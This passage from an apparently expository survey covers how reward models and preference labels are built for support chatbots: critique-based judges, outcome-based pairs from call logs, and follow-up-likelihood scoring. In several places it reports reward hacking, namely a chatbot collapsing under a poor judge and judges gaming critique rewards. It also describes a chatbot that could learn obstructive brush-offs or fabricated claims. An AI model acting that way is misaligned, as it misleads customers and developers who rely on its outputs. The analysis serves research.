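Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, tested the approach without human labels. They had several small models answer 10,000 public instructions and a stronger teacher model choose between the answers. They then trained the same 3-billion-parameter reward model on these synthetic preferences in several ways, including Ye and colleagues' method and CLoud, in which the reward model writes its own critique before scoring. The last two columns show average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

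| Method | Critique at scoring time | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | By the teacher | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| CLoud | By the reward model | 64.2 | 68.1 |
| RM-Distiller | None | 79.5 | 80.2 |

So critiques can help even when a model supplied the labels. But CLoud did worse than using no critiques, probably because a 3-billion-parameter model writes poor critiques, as LLaMA2-7B-Chat did for Ye and colleagues.

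RM-Distiller uses the critique earlier, to make the training pair. The teacher compares the rejected reply with its own answer and identifies what is wrong. It then rewrites the rejected reply with as few changes as possible, and the result becomes the chosen reply. In the paper's example, a rejected answer tells a Python user to fetch the last item of a list with `L[0]`, and the teacher changes only that, to `L[-1]`. The two replies have the same length and tone, so the reward model can't learn to prefer one for its style.

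The teacher also scores both versions, and the reward model learns to reproduce the gap between the scores. With *s* for the teacher's score, this part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big] - \big[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If the teacher gives the rejected reply a 3 and the rewritten one an 8, the reward model should put them 5 points apart. Plain Bradley-Terry training would use only which reply was better.

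The idea suits support data well, because a firm has plenty of mediocre replies and needs a better version of each to pair with it. But the teacher could easily make things up. In the reply about the late parcel, it might write "I've asked the courier to search for it" when nobody has. To rewrite the reply honestly, it would need access to the order system and the company's rules, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test anything like that. They did use the finished reward model to train chatbots. With one standard algorithm, the chatbot's win rate on a test of general instructions was 16.9 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for plain Bradley-Terry. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, which may have favoured their method.

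### A right verdict for a wrong reason

A judge model that compares two replies can pick the right one half the time by guessing, so its critique may be wrong even when its verdict is right. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is comforting and ends with three bullet points, and the other lectures about the amygdala. The judge model correctly prefers the comforting reply, but its critique gives the bullet points as the reason. A chatbot trained on such verdicts may learn to write more bullet points.

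To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues need a reference critique for each pair. For pairs from HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of human annotators into one. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the judge model's critique named the same decisive points. A vague remark that one reply is "more detailed" counts as a miss. If *A* is the share of right verdicts and *S* the share of those right verdicts that have a wrong critique, the share of cases with both right is

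$$F = A\,(1 - S).$$

The table gives the results on HelpSteer3 in per cent.

| Judge model | Right verdicts (*A*) | Of these, wrong critique (*S*) | Both right (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

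These models differ little in the first column but widely in the last. Gemini 3 Pro's own result makes it look better than it is, since it also wrote the references and did the checking. Lai and colleagues had people repeat the check on 53 cases, and Gemini agreed well with the human checkers (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but the sample is small and covers only one model's critiques. The judge models are from 2025, and current ones may do better, since stronger models generally had fewer wrong critiques.

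In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques directly with the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments. They found flawed critiques behind 44 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter judge model's right verdicts and 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, where Lai and colleagues had found 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro using the same comments. On mathematics problems, by contrast, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because the answers are hard to guess.

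In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, then counted how many of them a judge model found. The judge could list only five reasons, and each could match only one human point. In one example, the task was to write adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the right response. The human expert gave four reasons, including that the losing response broke the limit and never named the product. Three of the four were among o3's reasons, but none were among those from o3-mini, which listed the winner's emoji and a heading that claimed to keep within the limit.

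Across 19 models, even the best recovered only about 40 per cent of the points that human annotators made. A judge model's other reasons may still be correct, because they may describe real faults that the annotators missed. I would therefore trust these measures more for ranking judge models than for estimating their absolute error rates.

They all compare one text with another, so they don't show whether the critique influenced the verdict. A model could write an excellent critique and still choose a response by its length. One could test this by editing the critique, for example deleting the sentence about the Friday deadline, and checking whether the score changes.

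### What wrong reasons do to the chatbot

Lai and colleagues used two of the judge models in the table, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same chatbot. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gives far more wrong critiques. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B learned to hack the reward, and its results on independent tests collapsed.

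Across the judge models used for training, the chatbot's final quality had a correlation of 0.95 with *F* on HelpSteer3 but only 0.37 with plain accuracy. The comparison covers few models, most of them closely related, and the one collapse could account for much of the correlation. The tests mostly covered mathematics, science, code and general instructions. Still, a company that picks a judge model by accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong one.

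Developers usually reward a judge model whenever its verdict matches the label and ignore its critique, which can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but the share of right verdicts with a wrong critique also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter version did not get worse on that dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a clearer decline in the critiques' content. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from about 18 per cent before training to 62 per cent afterwards. Checking the facts takes more work and earns no extra reward if praise leads to the same verdict.

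This matters especially for synthetic preferences. If the labels come from customer sentiment, a judge model trained on them can learn to predict the customer's mood and then justify its verdict with professional-sounding praise. The critique would make the label look better founded than it is.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

All three groups changed the reward so that a judge model needs a good critique to earn the full amount. Lai and colleagues pay 1 if both the verdict and the critique are right, and otherwise 0. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the listed reasons, which is higher when the points that people also made come first. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a bonus:

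$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right,} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the critique also matches the human one.} \end{cases}$$

The chatbots improved in each case. Four language models compared a chatbot that learned from Wang, Wang and colleagues' judge model with one whose judge model had learned from verdicts alone. The first chatbot won 52 per cent of the comparisons and lost 39 per cent. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the score for creative writing rose from 62 to 69 per cent. Lai and colleagues report a smaller gain, from 59.4 to 61.7 on average across eight tests.

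Critiques are open to reward hacking too. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge model for covering as many human points as possible, it wrote far too many critiques. With a more balanced measure, it later learned to repeat the same critique, so they had to add an instruction to check for repetition. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

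The difficulty for a support team is getting reference critiques. Asking another model whether a critique is right, without giving it a reference, works badly. On 49 cases that Wang, Wang and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 86 per cent when it could compare the main points with a human critique. For pairs without human critiques, they train a second model on the pairs that have them. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their training references, which needs no human critiques but teaches the judge model Gemini's reasons.

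None of this work used support conversations. The human critiques in all three papers come mainly from HelpSteer3, whose annotators could not know a company's refund rules. A team could have its own senior agents write critiques for about a hundred replies, which is much less work than labelling thousands of pairs, and use them to test a judge model before trusting its labels. Giving the judge model a rubric with the company's rules would also help it look for the right faults.

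### Order, number of replies and cost

A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can influence the score only if it comes first. Ye and colleagues had Command R+ rate single replies from 0 to 10, with and without writing a critique first. On reasoning tasks, it picked the better reply 7 per cent of the time without a critique and 37 per cent with one. Both figures are low because the model often gave the two replies the same score, which counted as an error. The critique broke some of these ties. On ordinary chat, it raised accuracy only from 55 to 57 per cent.

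A critique written after the score can only justify it, and a model will readily do that. For datasets without human comments, for example, Lai and colleagues' prompt gives Gemini the right answer and asks it to explain why that reply is better, citing tone or formatting if there is no material difference. Gemini would presumably argue just as fluently for a wrong answer. Lee and Han don't show the template for their T5 scorer, so it isn't clear whether the score or the critique comes first.

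One model can also learn both steps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, trained a scorer for personal preferences on synthetic critiques and scores. With *k* for the critique and *s* for the score, and leaving out the sum over reasoning steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(k \mid x, y) - \log P(s \mid k, x, y).$$

The second term makes the score depend on the critique, at least formally. A chatbot trained with this scorer followed users' preferences only slightly more often than one trained with plain SFT (84.7 per cent of cases against 83.3 per cent).

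Scoring without a critique remains a serious option, particularly for small models. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared reward models on seven tests. Three score-only models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 66 and 69 per cent, while their own critique-writing model with 7 billion averaged 65. The 32-billion-parameter version of their model averaged 73 per cent, compared with 72 for a score-only model with 70 billion. The models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

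Judging two replies together makes it easier to see how they differ and avoids most ties, but it doesn't give each reply its own score. To get one, Lai and colleagues compared each new reply with a fixed reference reply and assigned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a tournament. Comparing every pair among eight drafts of one support reply takes 28 critiques, while scoring each draft separately takes eight. Pairwise verdicts are enough for a firm that only wants preference pairs and doesn't plan to score new replies.

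Producing the critiques once is cheap. Wang, Wang and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $2 for GPT-5 mini and $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model reads 1,000 tokens of conversation and writes a 150-token critique, and every token costs the listed price, one critique costs about 0.2 cents with GPT-5 mini and 1.7 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Critiques for both replies in 10,000 pairs would then cost about $46 or $345, far less than an annotation contract.

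During reinforcement learning, the scorer has to judge every reply the chatbot generates. At the same rates, a run with a million replies would cost $2,300 or $17,250, and writing the critiques would also slow it down. Lai and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro too expensive for checking critiques during training and used an open model instead. RM-Distiller avoids this recurring cost because the teacher writes its critiques while building the pairs, and the finished reward model only has to produce a number.

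## Self-Preference, which labels replies by the outcome of the call

Gao and colleagues built their preference pairs from how each call-centre conversation ended, whereas sentiment scores and critiques depend on how a model interprets the text. A FinVolution marketing call counted as a success if the customer logged in to the company's app afterwards, which happened in 40 per cent of cases. A customer-service session counted as a success if the customer never asked for a transfer to a human agent, which was true of 78 per cent of sessions.

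Self-Preference uses the outcomes of whole calls to judge the individual replies in a preference pair. It finds calls that reached the same point, groups them by what the agent said next, and compares how often each outcome followed.

### From calls to sequences of labels

No two calls use exactly the same words, so the method first groups similar messages. It describes each message with two sets of numbers. One reflects its words and short phrases, with more weight on the distinctive ones, and the other comes from an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then groups agent and customer messages separately, without a preset number of groups.

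After this step, a call is just a sequence of labels, such as R7, U2, R3, U9, where R marks the agent's messages and U the customer's. Gao and colleagues define a reply's history as the three turns before it, or six labels.

A bad grouping would make the later steps unreliable. For example, "We have issued your refund" and "We cannot issue your refund" share a topic and most of their words. If both are in the same group, the method treats opposite answers as the same reply. Gao and colleagues call good clustering a prerequisite, but they don't report how good theirs was or how many groups it produced.

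### The conditional probability ratio

Write *H* for a history and *R* for a type of reply, meaning one group of agent messages. The method computes two success rates:

$$V(H) = \frac{\text{successful calls that contain } H}{\text{all calls that contain } H}, \qquad V(R,H) = \frac{\text{successful calls in which } R \text{ follows } H}{\text{all calls in which } R \text{ follows } H}.$$

The conditional probability ratio is the second divided by the first:

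$$\text{CPR}(R,H) = \frac{V(R,H)}{V(H)}.$$

Suppose an agent has mentioned a credit offer and the customer has asked what it costs. This history occurred in 200 calls, 80 of which led to a login, so *V(H)* is 0.40. The agents gave three types of reply.

| Type of reply | Calls | Logins | Success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the rate and explains where to find the offer in the app | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
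| B: repeats the offer | 60 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| C: suggests another call later | 90 | 29 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

We get the same ratio if we start from the successful calls. Type A makes up 25 per cent of all replies but 37.5 per cent of those in successful calls, and 37.5 divided by 25 is 1.5. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) used a ratio of this form to work out which of a learning program's past actions mattered. A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant to the outcome. The program chose its actions using only its current state, whereas a telephone agent may know things that are not in the transcript.

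Dividing by *V(H)* makes the ratio easier to read but doesn't affect the pairs. The method only compares replies to the same history, so the plain success rates would rank them the same way.

### How the pairs come about

The agent's actual reply is always the chosen one. The rejected reply is drawn at random from the type with the next lower ratio among those that followed the same history. An actual reply of type A is paired with one from B, and a type B reply with one from C. A type C reply yields no pair because no type ranks below it.

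The 200 calls thus produce 110 pairs. In 60 of them, the chosen reply is type B, which did worse than the average for this history. DPO can still learn the right order from these pairs, since A beats B and B beats C. ORPO is affected more because it also imitates every chosen reply, and here it would imitate B more often than A. The outcome of an individual call does not affect the labels either, so the 20 type A replies that did not lead to a login still count as chosen.

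Taking the nearest type below also favours the least certain comparisons. If A and B, at 60 and 35 per cent, were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide only about 1 per cent of the time. For B and C, at 35 and 32 per cent, the figure is about 70 per cent. More than half of the pairs in the example come from comparing B and C, and DPO gives them the same weight as the others. Requiring a minimum gap would remove them. That would leave fewer pairs, and the replies in each would probably be easier to tell apart, but the labels would be much more reliable.

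The random draw also lets a model tell the chosen reply from the rejected one by how well each fits the conversation, without learning which replies lead to logins. The chosen reply was said to this customer, while the rejected one usually comes from another customer's call and may mention the wrong amount or answer a slightly different question.

### Higher ratings from experts and GPT-4

Gao and colleagues split their 15,596 service sessions and 7,140 marketing sessions into training, validation and test sets. The training sessions yielded 8,044 preference pairs for service and 5,426 for marketing. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model, with SFT and then DPO. For ORPO they started from the original Qwen model. Each finished model wrote a reply at every agent turn of the test conversations. GPT-4 scored all the replies, and senior business experts scored those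 in a random sample of 300 dialogues.

The table shows the average scores for customer service.

| Criterion | Experts, SFT | Experts, DPO | GPT-4, SFT | GPT-4, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 4.72 | 6.36 | 6.43 | 7.15 |
| Avoiding transfer requests | 4.74 | 5.94 | 8.33 | 8.72 |
| User satisfaction | 4.82 | 6.02 | 6.32 | 6.86 |
| Memory and consistency | 5.09 | 6.42 | 7.10 | 7.54 |
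| Coherence and efficiency | 5.11 | 6.38 | 7.06 | 7.43 |

These gains are large, and Gao and colleagues, unlike Lee and Han, had people confirm them. But although the labels came only from transfer requests, the experts' scores rose by at least 1.2 points on every criterion, and avoiding transfer requests tied for the smallest gain. We would expect such an even improvement if the model had mostly learned to write replies that fit the conversation. The experts could also have formed one general impression of each reply and let it influence all five scores. Training on pairs with a randomly chosen rejected type would show how much the outcomes contributed.

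On the real marketing calls, GPT-4's score for conversion efficiency rose from 4.71 to 5.96. The DPO and ORPO models received identical scores, to two decimal places, on four of the five criteria. This is strange for two methods with different starting points, and one row of the table may be a copy of the other.

On the simulated marketing dialogues, the gains nearly vanished. DPO improved no criterion by more than 0.11 points, and ORPO scored 7.54 for conversion efficiency, just below SFT's 7.55. Gao and colleagues used a probability model that followed the real success rate to assign login outcomes, rather than having simulated customers decide whether to log in. If that model ignored what the agent said, the ratios contained only noise. The lack of improvement would then be evidence that real outcomes matter, since the fit of the replies alone should have helped here too.

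This evidence is weak, though, because the SFT model already scored between 7.55 and 8.78 on the simulated calls, which left less room for improvement. Simulated agents may also speak so generically that a reply taken from another call fits just as well.

The abstract reports a "strong positive correlation with target business metrics", but the paper measures neither metric for the new models. The customers in the test calls had responded to the original agents, so GPT-4 and the experts could only estimate whether a different reply would have prevented a transfer request, which only a live test could establish.

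### Keen customers and good replies

The ratio measures how often success followed a reply, which may differ from how much the reply helped. Suppose 80 of the 200 customers in the example are keen on the offer and 120 are not. Keen customers log in 70 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, whatever the agent says. Agents can hear the difference and mostly give the full details to customers who sound keen.

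| Type of reply | Keen customers | Other customers | Expected logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 28 + 2 = 30 |
| B | 18 | 42 | 12.6 + 8.4 = 21 |
| C | 22 | 68 | 15.4 + 13.6 = 29 |

These are the figures that gave ratios of 1.5, 0.875 and 0.81, yet the replies had no effect. A chatbot trained on the pairs would give everyone the full details, and the number of logins would stay the same.

The customer's keenness confounds the labels because it influences both the reply and the outcome. FinVolution's transcripts of audio recordings omit tone of voice, and the three-turn history leaves out anything the customer revealed earlier. The agent's skill is another confounder. If skilled agents share a favourite greeting, the greeting gets credit for everything else they do well.

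*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) tested how such a false signal affects a language model. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays tend to get more votes, probably because more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of the Monday answers and built preference pairs from the votes. The word "Happy" appeared in 13.7 per cent of the answers from a model trained with SFT, close to its share of the training data. With DPO it appeared in 21.2 per cent, so preference training made the useless phrase more common than it was in the data.

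Historical outcomes can still be useful. In another experiment, Loghmani used headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different versions to randomly selected visitors. A model trained on these comparisons scored 0.82 at picking the better headline, where guessing scores 0.5. A second model, trained on only one headline from each test and its click rate, still scored 0.74 with about a quarter of the data. Call logs are probably harder to learn from, because agents choose their replies to suit the customer, whereas Loghmani randomly chose which version of each headline to keep.

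A company can subtract a confounder's estimated effect from the outcome before training, but only if it has recorded the confounder. Loghmani tried this on simulated clicks for sports headlines, where the right strategy was to write cheerfully. In the harder version, sad news drew more readers. Training on the raw clicks produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, hardly better than the 0.48 from SFT. After the correction, the average rose to 0.85, near the 0.88 from training on a reward without the confounder. FinVolution could correct for a customer's earlier logins in the same way, and perhaps for tone of voice if it still has the recordings.

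Random assignment is the more dependable remedy. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, show how to combine a randomised sample with a larger body of ordinary data. A predictor *g*, which may have learned from confounded logs, first estimates the outcome of each reply *y* that the new model would write. The randomised sample then corrects the estimate:

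$$\hat V = \operatorname{mean}\big[g(y)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{rand}}(y_i)}\big(Y_i - g(y_i)\big).$$

Here *Y_i* is the real outcome of randomised call *i*, and the fraction is the new chatbot's probability of giving that reply divided by the probability that the experiment assigned it. If the experiment used reply A in a quarter of calls and the new chatbot would use it in half, each call with A counts double. The result is unbiased even if *g* is wrong, as long as the company knows the probabilities it used in the experiment.

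In a call centre this could mean picking at random between two acceptable replies at one common point in the conversation. About 1,500 calls per reply would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in logins from 40 to 45 per cent. Collecting that many calls is feasible for a few frequent situations but not for every turn.

The method of Lin and colleagues also requires that every reply the new model might give had some chance of appearing in the experiment. FinVolution's service data may not meet this condition. Gao and colleagues describe their records as conversations with human agents, but they also count requests for "manual service", which suggests that an automated system handled those sessions first. An automated system that doesn't process tone of voice can't react to it, which removes one source of confounding. But if the system always gives the same type of reply after the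 same history, the data contain no other types to compare it with.

### Histories that hardly ever repeat

Even without confounding, the method needs the same history to occur many times. With 20 groups on each side, six labels allow 64 million different histories. Real conversations follow far fewer common paths, but the service training set contains only about 41,000 points with three turns before them, judging by the average call length. The set yielded about one pair for every five of those points. Gao and colleagues don't say what happened to the rest, but many histories were probably too rare for a second type of reply to have followed them.

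Small counts also produce extreme ratios. Suppose the history about the credit offer occurs in one more call, where the agent gives a new type of reply, D, and the customer logs in. D then has a success rate of 100 per cent and a ratio of about 2.5, so it outranks type A, which succeeded in 30 of 50 calls. If a history occurs only twice, with two different replies and one success, the ratios are 2 and 0. The paper mentions no minimum number of calls.

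A standard remedy is to pull each success rate towards the average for its history, and to pull harder when there are few calls. For a reply with *s* successes in *n* calls, the adjusted rate is

$$V'(R,H) = \frac{s + k\,V(H)}{n + k}.$$

With *k* set to 20, D's ratio falls to about 1.07 and A's only to about 1.35, so A again ranks first. Shortening the history to one or two turns would also increase the counts, but it would group less similar calls together.

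### A customer who gives up counts as a success

The service metric has a flaw that more data would not fix. It counts a call as a success when the customer doesn't ask for a human agent, whether because the problem was solved or because continuing seemed pointless.

Suppose customers want to change the phone number on an account and the chatbot can't do it. An honest reply explains this and offers a human agent, and 60 of 100 customers accept. Another reply tells them to try again in 24 hours, and only 10 of 100 ask for a person. If accepting the offer counts as a transfer request, the honest reply has a success rate of 40 per cent and the brush-off 90 per cent. The chatbot changes nobody's number in either case, but the method will label the brush-off as the chosen reply whenever it pairs the two.

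Customers often leave without saying so. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied people who write to a company and give up waiting for an agent without closing the chat. At one American telecoms company, they accounted for 12.6 per cent of all conversations and 71.3 per cent of all abandonment. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, companies count such customers as served. These people were waiting in a queue rather than talking to a chatbot, but the paper also cites an estimate that 17 per cent of callers abandon automated phone menus, which is closer to FinVolution's situation.

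Satisfaction ratings would expose some of these failures, but few customers leave one, only about one in eighteen in Potteiger's support data.

FinVolution's chatbot showed no sign of becoming obstructive. The experts' scores rose more for problem-solving than for avoiding transfers, and obstruction should produce the opposite pattern. But the chatbot was trained with DPO on a fixed set of real replies. Reinforcement learning against the same metric would let a chatbot try new ways to discourage people and would reward those that worked.

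Rewarding transfers instead would be no better, since repeat contacts rose after transfers in the Alibaba experiment. A better label would count a service call as a success only if the customer neither asked for a person nor came back about the same problem, by any channel, within a week. Calls that simply stop could count as unknown. Gao and colleagues' formulas would work unchanged with this label.

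### Asking a model who deserves the credit

Other researchers have avoided the problem of rare histories by having a language model read the whole conversation and divide up the outcome. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) applied this to 1,656 recorded video conversations, after which the participants rated how positive they had felt. OpenAI's o3-mini received a transcript and the final rating *S*, and had to give each of the speaker's turns a reward *r_t* so that

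$$\sum_t r_t = S.$$

A small reward model learned to predict these rewards from the text and was then used to train a chatbot based on Llama 2. When asked which chatbots they would talk to again, crowd workers named this one in 20 per cent of cases and Llama 2 without this training in 16 per cent. They named a chatbot trained with an older method, which used hand-designed rules to read facial expressions, in 23 per cent.

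The predicted rewards added up to nearly the right totals, with a squared error of about 25, compared with 172 for the best older method that used only the final rating. But a correct total doesn't show whether the right turns got the credit, since a rating of 10 could be two fives or a ten and a zero. The text-only rewards were no higher on turns where the listener looked pleased. When o3-mini also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice, the rewards were slightly higher on those turns. According to the paper, small changes to the prompt can shift the rewards considerably. Because the model is given the final rating in advance, it can also find a plausible turn to blame in any conversation that ended badly.

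*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) uses less exact ratings from a model. The model sees examples of successful and failed support dialogues, then rates each turn of a new failed one from 1 (no contribution to the failure) to 5 (decisive). These ratings could help a company find the few turns worth using for preference pairs, instead of making a pair at every point where the counts allow one.

### Forecasting the outcome after each possible reply

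Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, look for decisive moments before anyone has replied. They worked with Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, and wanted to predict whether the person in crisis would abandon the conversation. At each point a language model writes ten possible replies, and a second model forecasts the chance of abandonment after each one. If the forecasts vary widely, the choice of reply matters:

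$$\text{PIV} = \operatorname{Var}_{y}\big[P(\text{abandonment} \mid x, y)\big].$$

If the ten forecasts are all near 30 per cent, almost any sensible reply will do. If they range from 10 to 60 per cent, the best and worst replies would make a natural preference pair, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't build any. The real counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer to answer when the forecasts varied most than when they varied least, so they seem to have sensed the difficulty too.

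A forecaster can handle a history that has never occurred, because it learns from similar ones. It doesn't remove confounding, since it learns from what happened after replies that counsellors chose for particular people. Its accuracy was also only 73 per cent on a test where half of the conversations ended in abandonment. But its definition of failure would suit customer support well. Crisis Text Line counts someone who stops answering as a failure, whereas FinVolution counts the same silence as a success.

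### Rewards for single turns in reinforcement learning

Ideally, a company would try several replies at the same point in a conversation and see how each version ended, but real customers can't have the same conversation twice. Simulating the customers makes this possible but quickly becomes expensive. *MICA* (2026), which trains chatbots for emotional support, notes that the number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. Four replies at each of six turns make 4,096 conversations. *MICA* instead combines each reply's immediate reward with the later rewards in the same dialogue.

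Three other papers from 2026 also combine a score for the whole conversation with rewards for single turns. In *EIBench*, a simulated user's emotional state changes after every reply, and the chatbot gets a reward for each improvement. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* has a simulated customer score the result, while a judge model checks each reply against weighted principles such as empathy and compliance with company rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, a study of sales chatbots, uses fixed rules for repetition, length and style. The principles and fixed rules reward good conduct at every turn, separately from the outcome, so a polite, compliant reply gets a reward even in a call that had no chance of success. They don't identify which reply caused the sale or solved the problem.

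## Follow-up Likelihood as Reward, which scores replies by imagined reactions

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for comparing replies that nobody has sent, called Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR). The Crisis Text Line forecaster could also compare unsent replies, but it first had to learn from finished conversations with known endings, which FLR does not need. FLR gives an ordinary instruction-tuned language model the conversation and a candidate reply, then uses the model to calculate how probable each of sixty ready-made reactions would be as the user's next message. A reply scores well if praise is likely to follow it and complaints are not.

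### Sixty stock phrases

Zhang and colleagues divide helpfulness into three categories (understanding, engagingness and instruction-following) and wrote ten positive and ten negative phrases for each. The model doesn't have to write anything. Since it gives a probability to every possible next token, the method can add a phrase to the conversation as the user's message and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a phrase *f* of *T* tokens,

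$$\log P(f \mid x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(f_i \mid x, y, f_{<i}).$$

The score for a category *t* is the average for its positive phrases minus the average for its negative ones, and the reply's final score is the mean of the three categories:

$$s_t(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f \in F_t^+} \log P(f \mid x,y) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{f \in F_t^-} \log P(f \mid x,y), \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_t s_t(x,y).$$

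In this example, the customer's parcel is five days late, and they need it by Friday. Reply A says the parcel has reached the local depot and will arrive on Thursday. Reply B tells the customer to keep an eye on the tracking page. The table uses phrases from the paper, but only one of each kind per category instead of ten, and the log probabilities are invented.

| Category | Phrase | After A | After B |
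|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "That makes perfect sense!" | −9 | −11 |
| Understanding | "That makes no sense!" | −12 | −10 |
| Engagingness | "This is very interesting." | −15 | −16 |
| Engagingness | "That's not very interesting." | −15 | −15 |
| Instruction-following | "You did a fantastic job following my instructions." | −24 | −27 |
| Instruction-following | "You didn't adhere to my instructions." | −20 | −18 |

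Reply A gets 3, 0 and −4 in the three categories, an average of −0.33. Reply B gets −1, −1 and −9, an average of −3.67. Both averages are negative, mainly because the praise for following instructions is long and rather odd after any reply. As with any reward model, only the difference matters, and A leads by 3.33. Half of that lead comes from the instruction-following phrases. The formula doesn't divide by the number of tokens, so long phrases can easily count for more than short ones.

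The policy model writes several replies to one message, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the chosen and rejected replies in a preference pair. If five replies score −0.3, −1.1, −1.4, −2.0 and −3.7, the first and last form the pair and the other three are not used. Zhang and colleagues take the extremes because they worry that pairs with nearly equal scores would interfere with the model's training. They drop any pair whose two scores are equal.

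Scoring several drafts for the same customer by imagined reactions avoids two of Sentimatic's problems: regression to the mean and the missing label when a customer leaves without writing again. Because Zhang and colleagues used open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a firm could run the whole procedure on its own machines without sending transcripts to anyone else.

### Agreement with labelled pairs

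Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on eight public datasets of labelled pairs, counting how often the preferred reply scored higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On four other datasets, in which people or GPT-4 had rated single replies, they measured the correlation between the ratings and the scores.

| Scorer | Pairs right, % | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
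| The reply's own likelihood (Llama 3 8B) | 56.26 | 0.106 |
| FLR with Qwen2 7B | 63.59 | 0.320 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge model | 65.65 | 0.126 |
| FLR with Llama 3 8B | 66.44 | 0.433 |
| Starling-RM-7B, a trained reward model | 69.28 | 0.485 |
| FLR with tuned Llama 3 8B | 71.02 | 0.577 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 76.34 | 0.496 |

The first row shows how well the same Llama model does when it picks the reply to which it assigns the higher probability. Scoring replies by the likelihood of follow-up messages instead adds ten points without further training. ArmoRM, which was trained on about a million annotated pairs, is still clearly better. Its average excludes one of the eight collections because ArmoRM was trained on it. On the other seven, untuned FLR averages 67.5 per cent, just under nine points behind ArmoRM.

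FLR's accuracy with Llama 3 varied widely across the eight sets. It got 90.5 per cent right on a set of easy chat comparisons, but between 55 and 59 per cent on each of four others. One of those four is HH-RLHF, in which people compared an assistant's replies in conversations that were often several turns long. HH-RLHF is probably the closest of the eight to support dialogue, and FLR scored 58.66 per cent on it. The best scorer on that set reached only 63.11 per cent, so noisy labels may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, if a firm's pairs were wrong two times in five, its chatbot would learn very slowly.

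The phrase "without any further training" also needs a qualification, because Zhang and colleagues list both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct among models that had already been trained with DPO. The stand-in was therefore shaped by someone's preference data, although the firm that uses it doesn't have to collect any.

### Praise, complaints and one very good question

Dropping either kind of phrase ruins the untuned scorer. These are the percentages of pairs that it got right with Llama 3.

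| Phrases used | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 66.44 | 71.02 |
| Positive only | 54.73 | 67.09 |
| Negative only | 57.50 | 56.27 |

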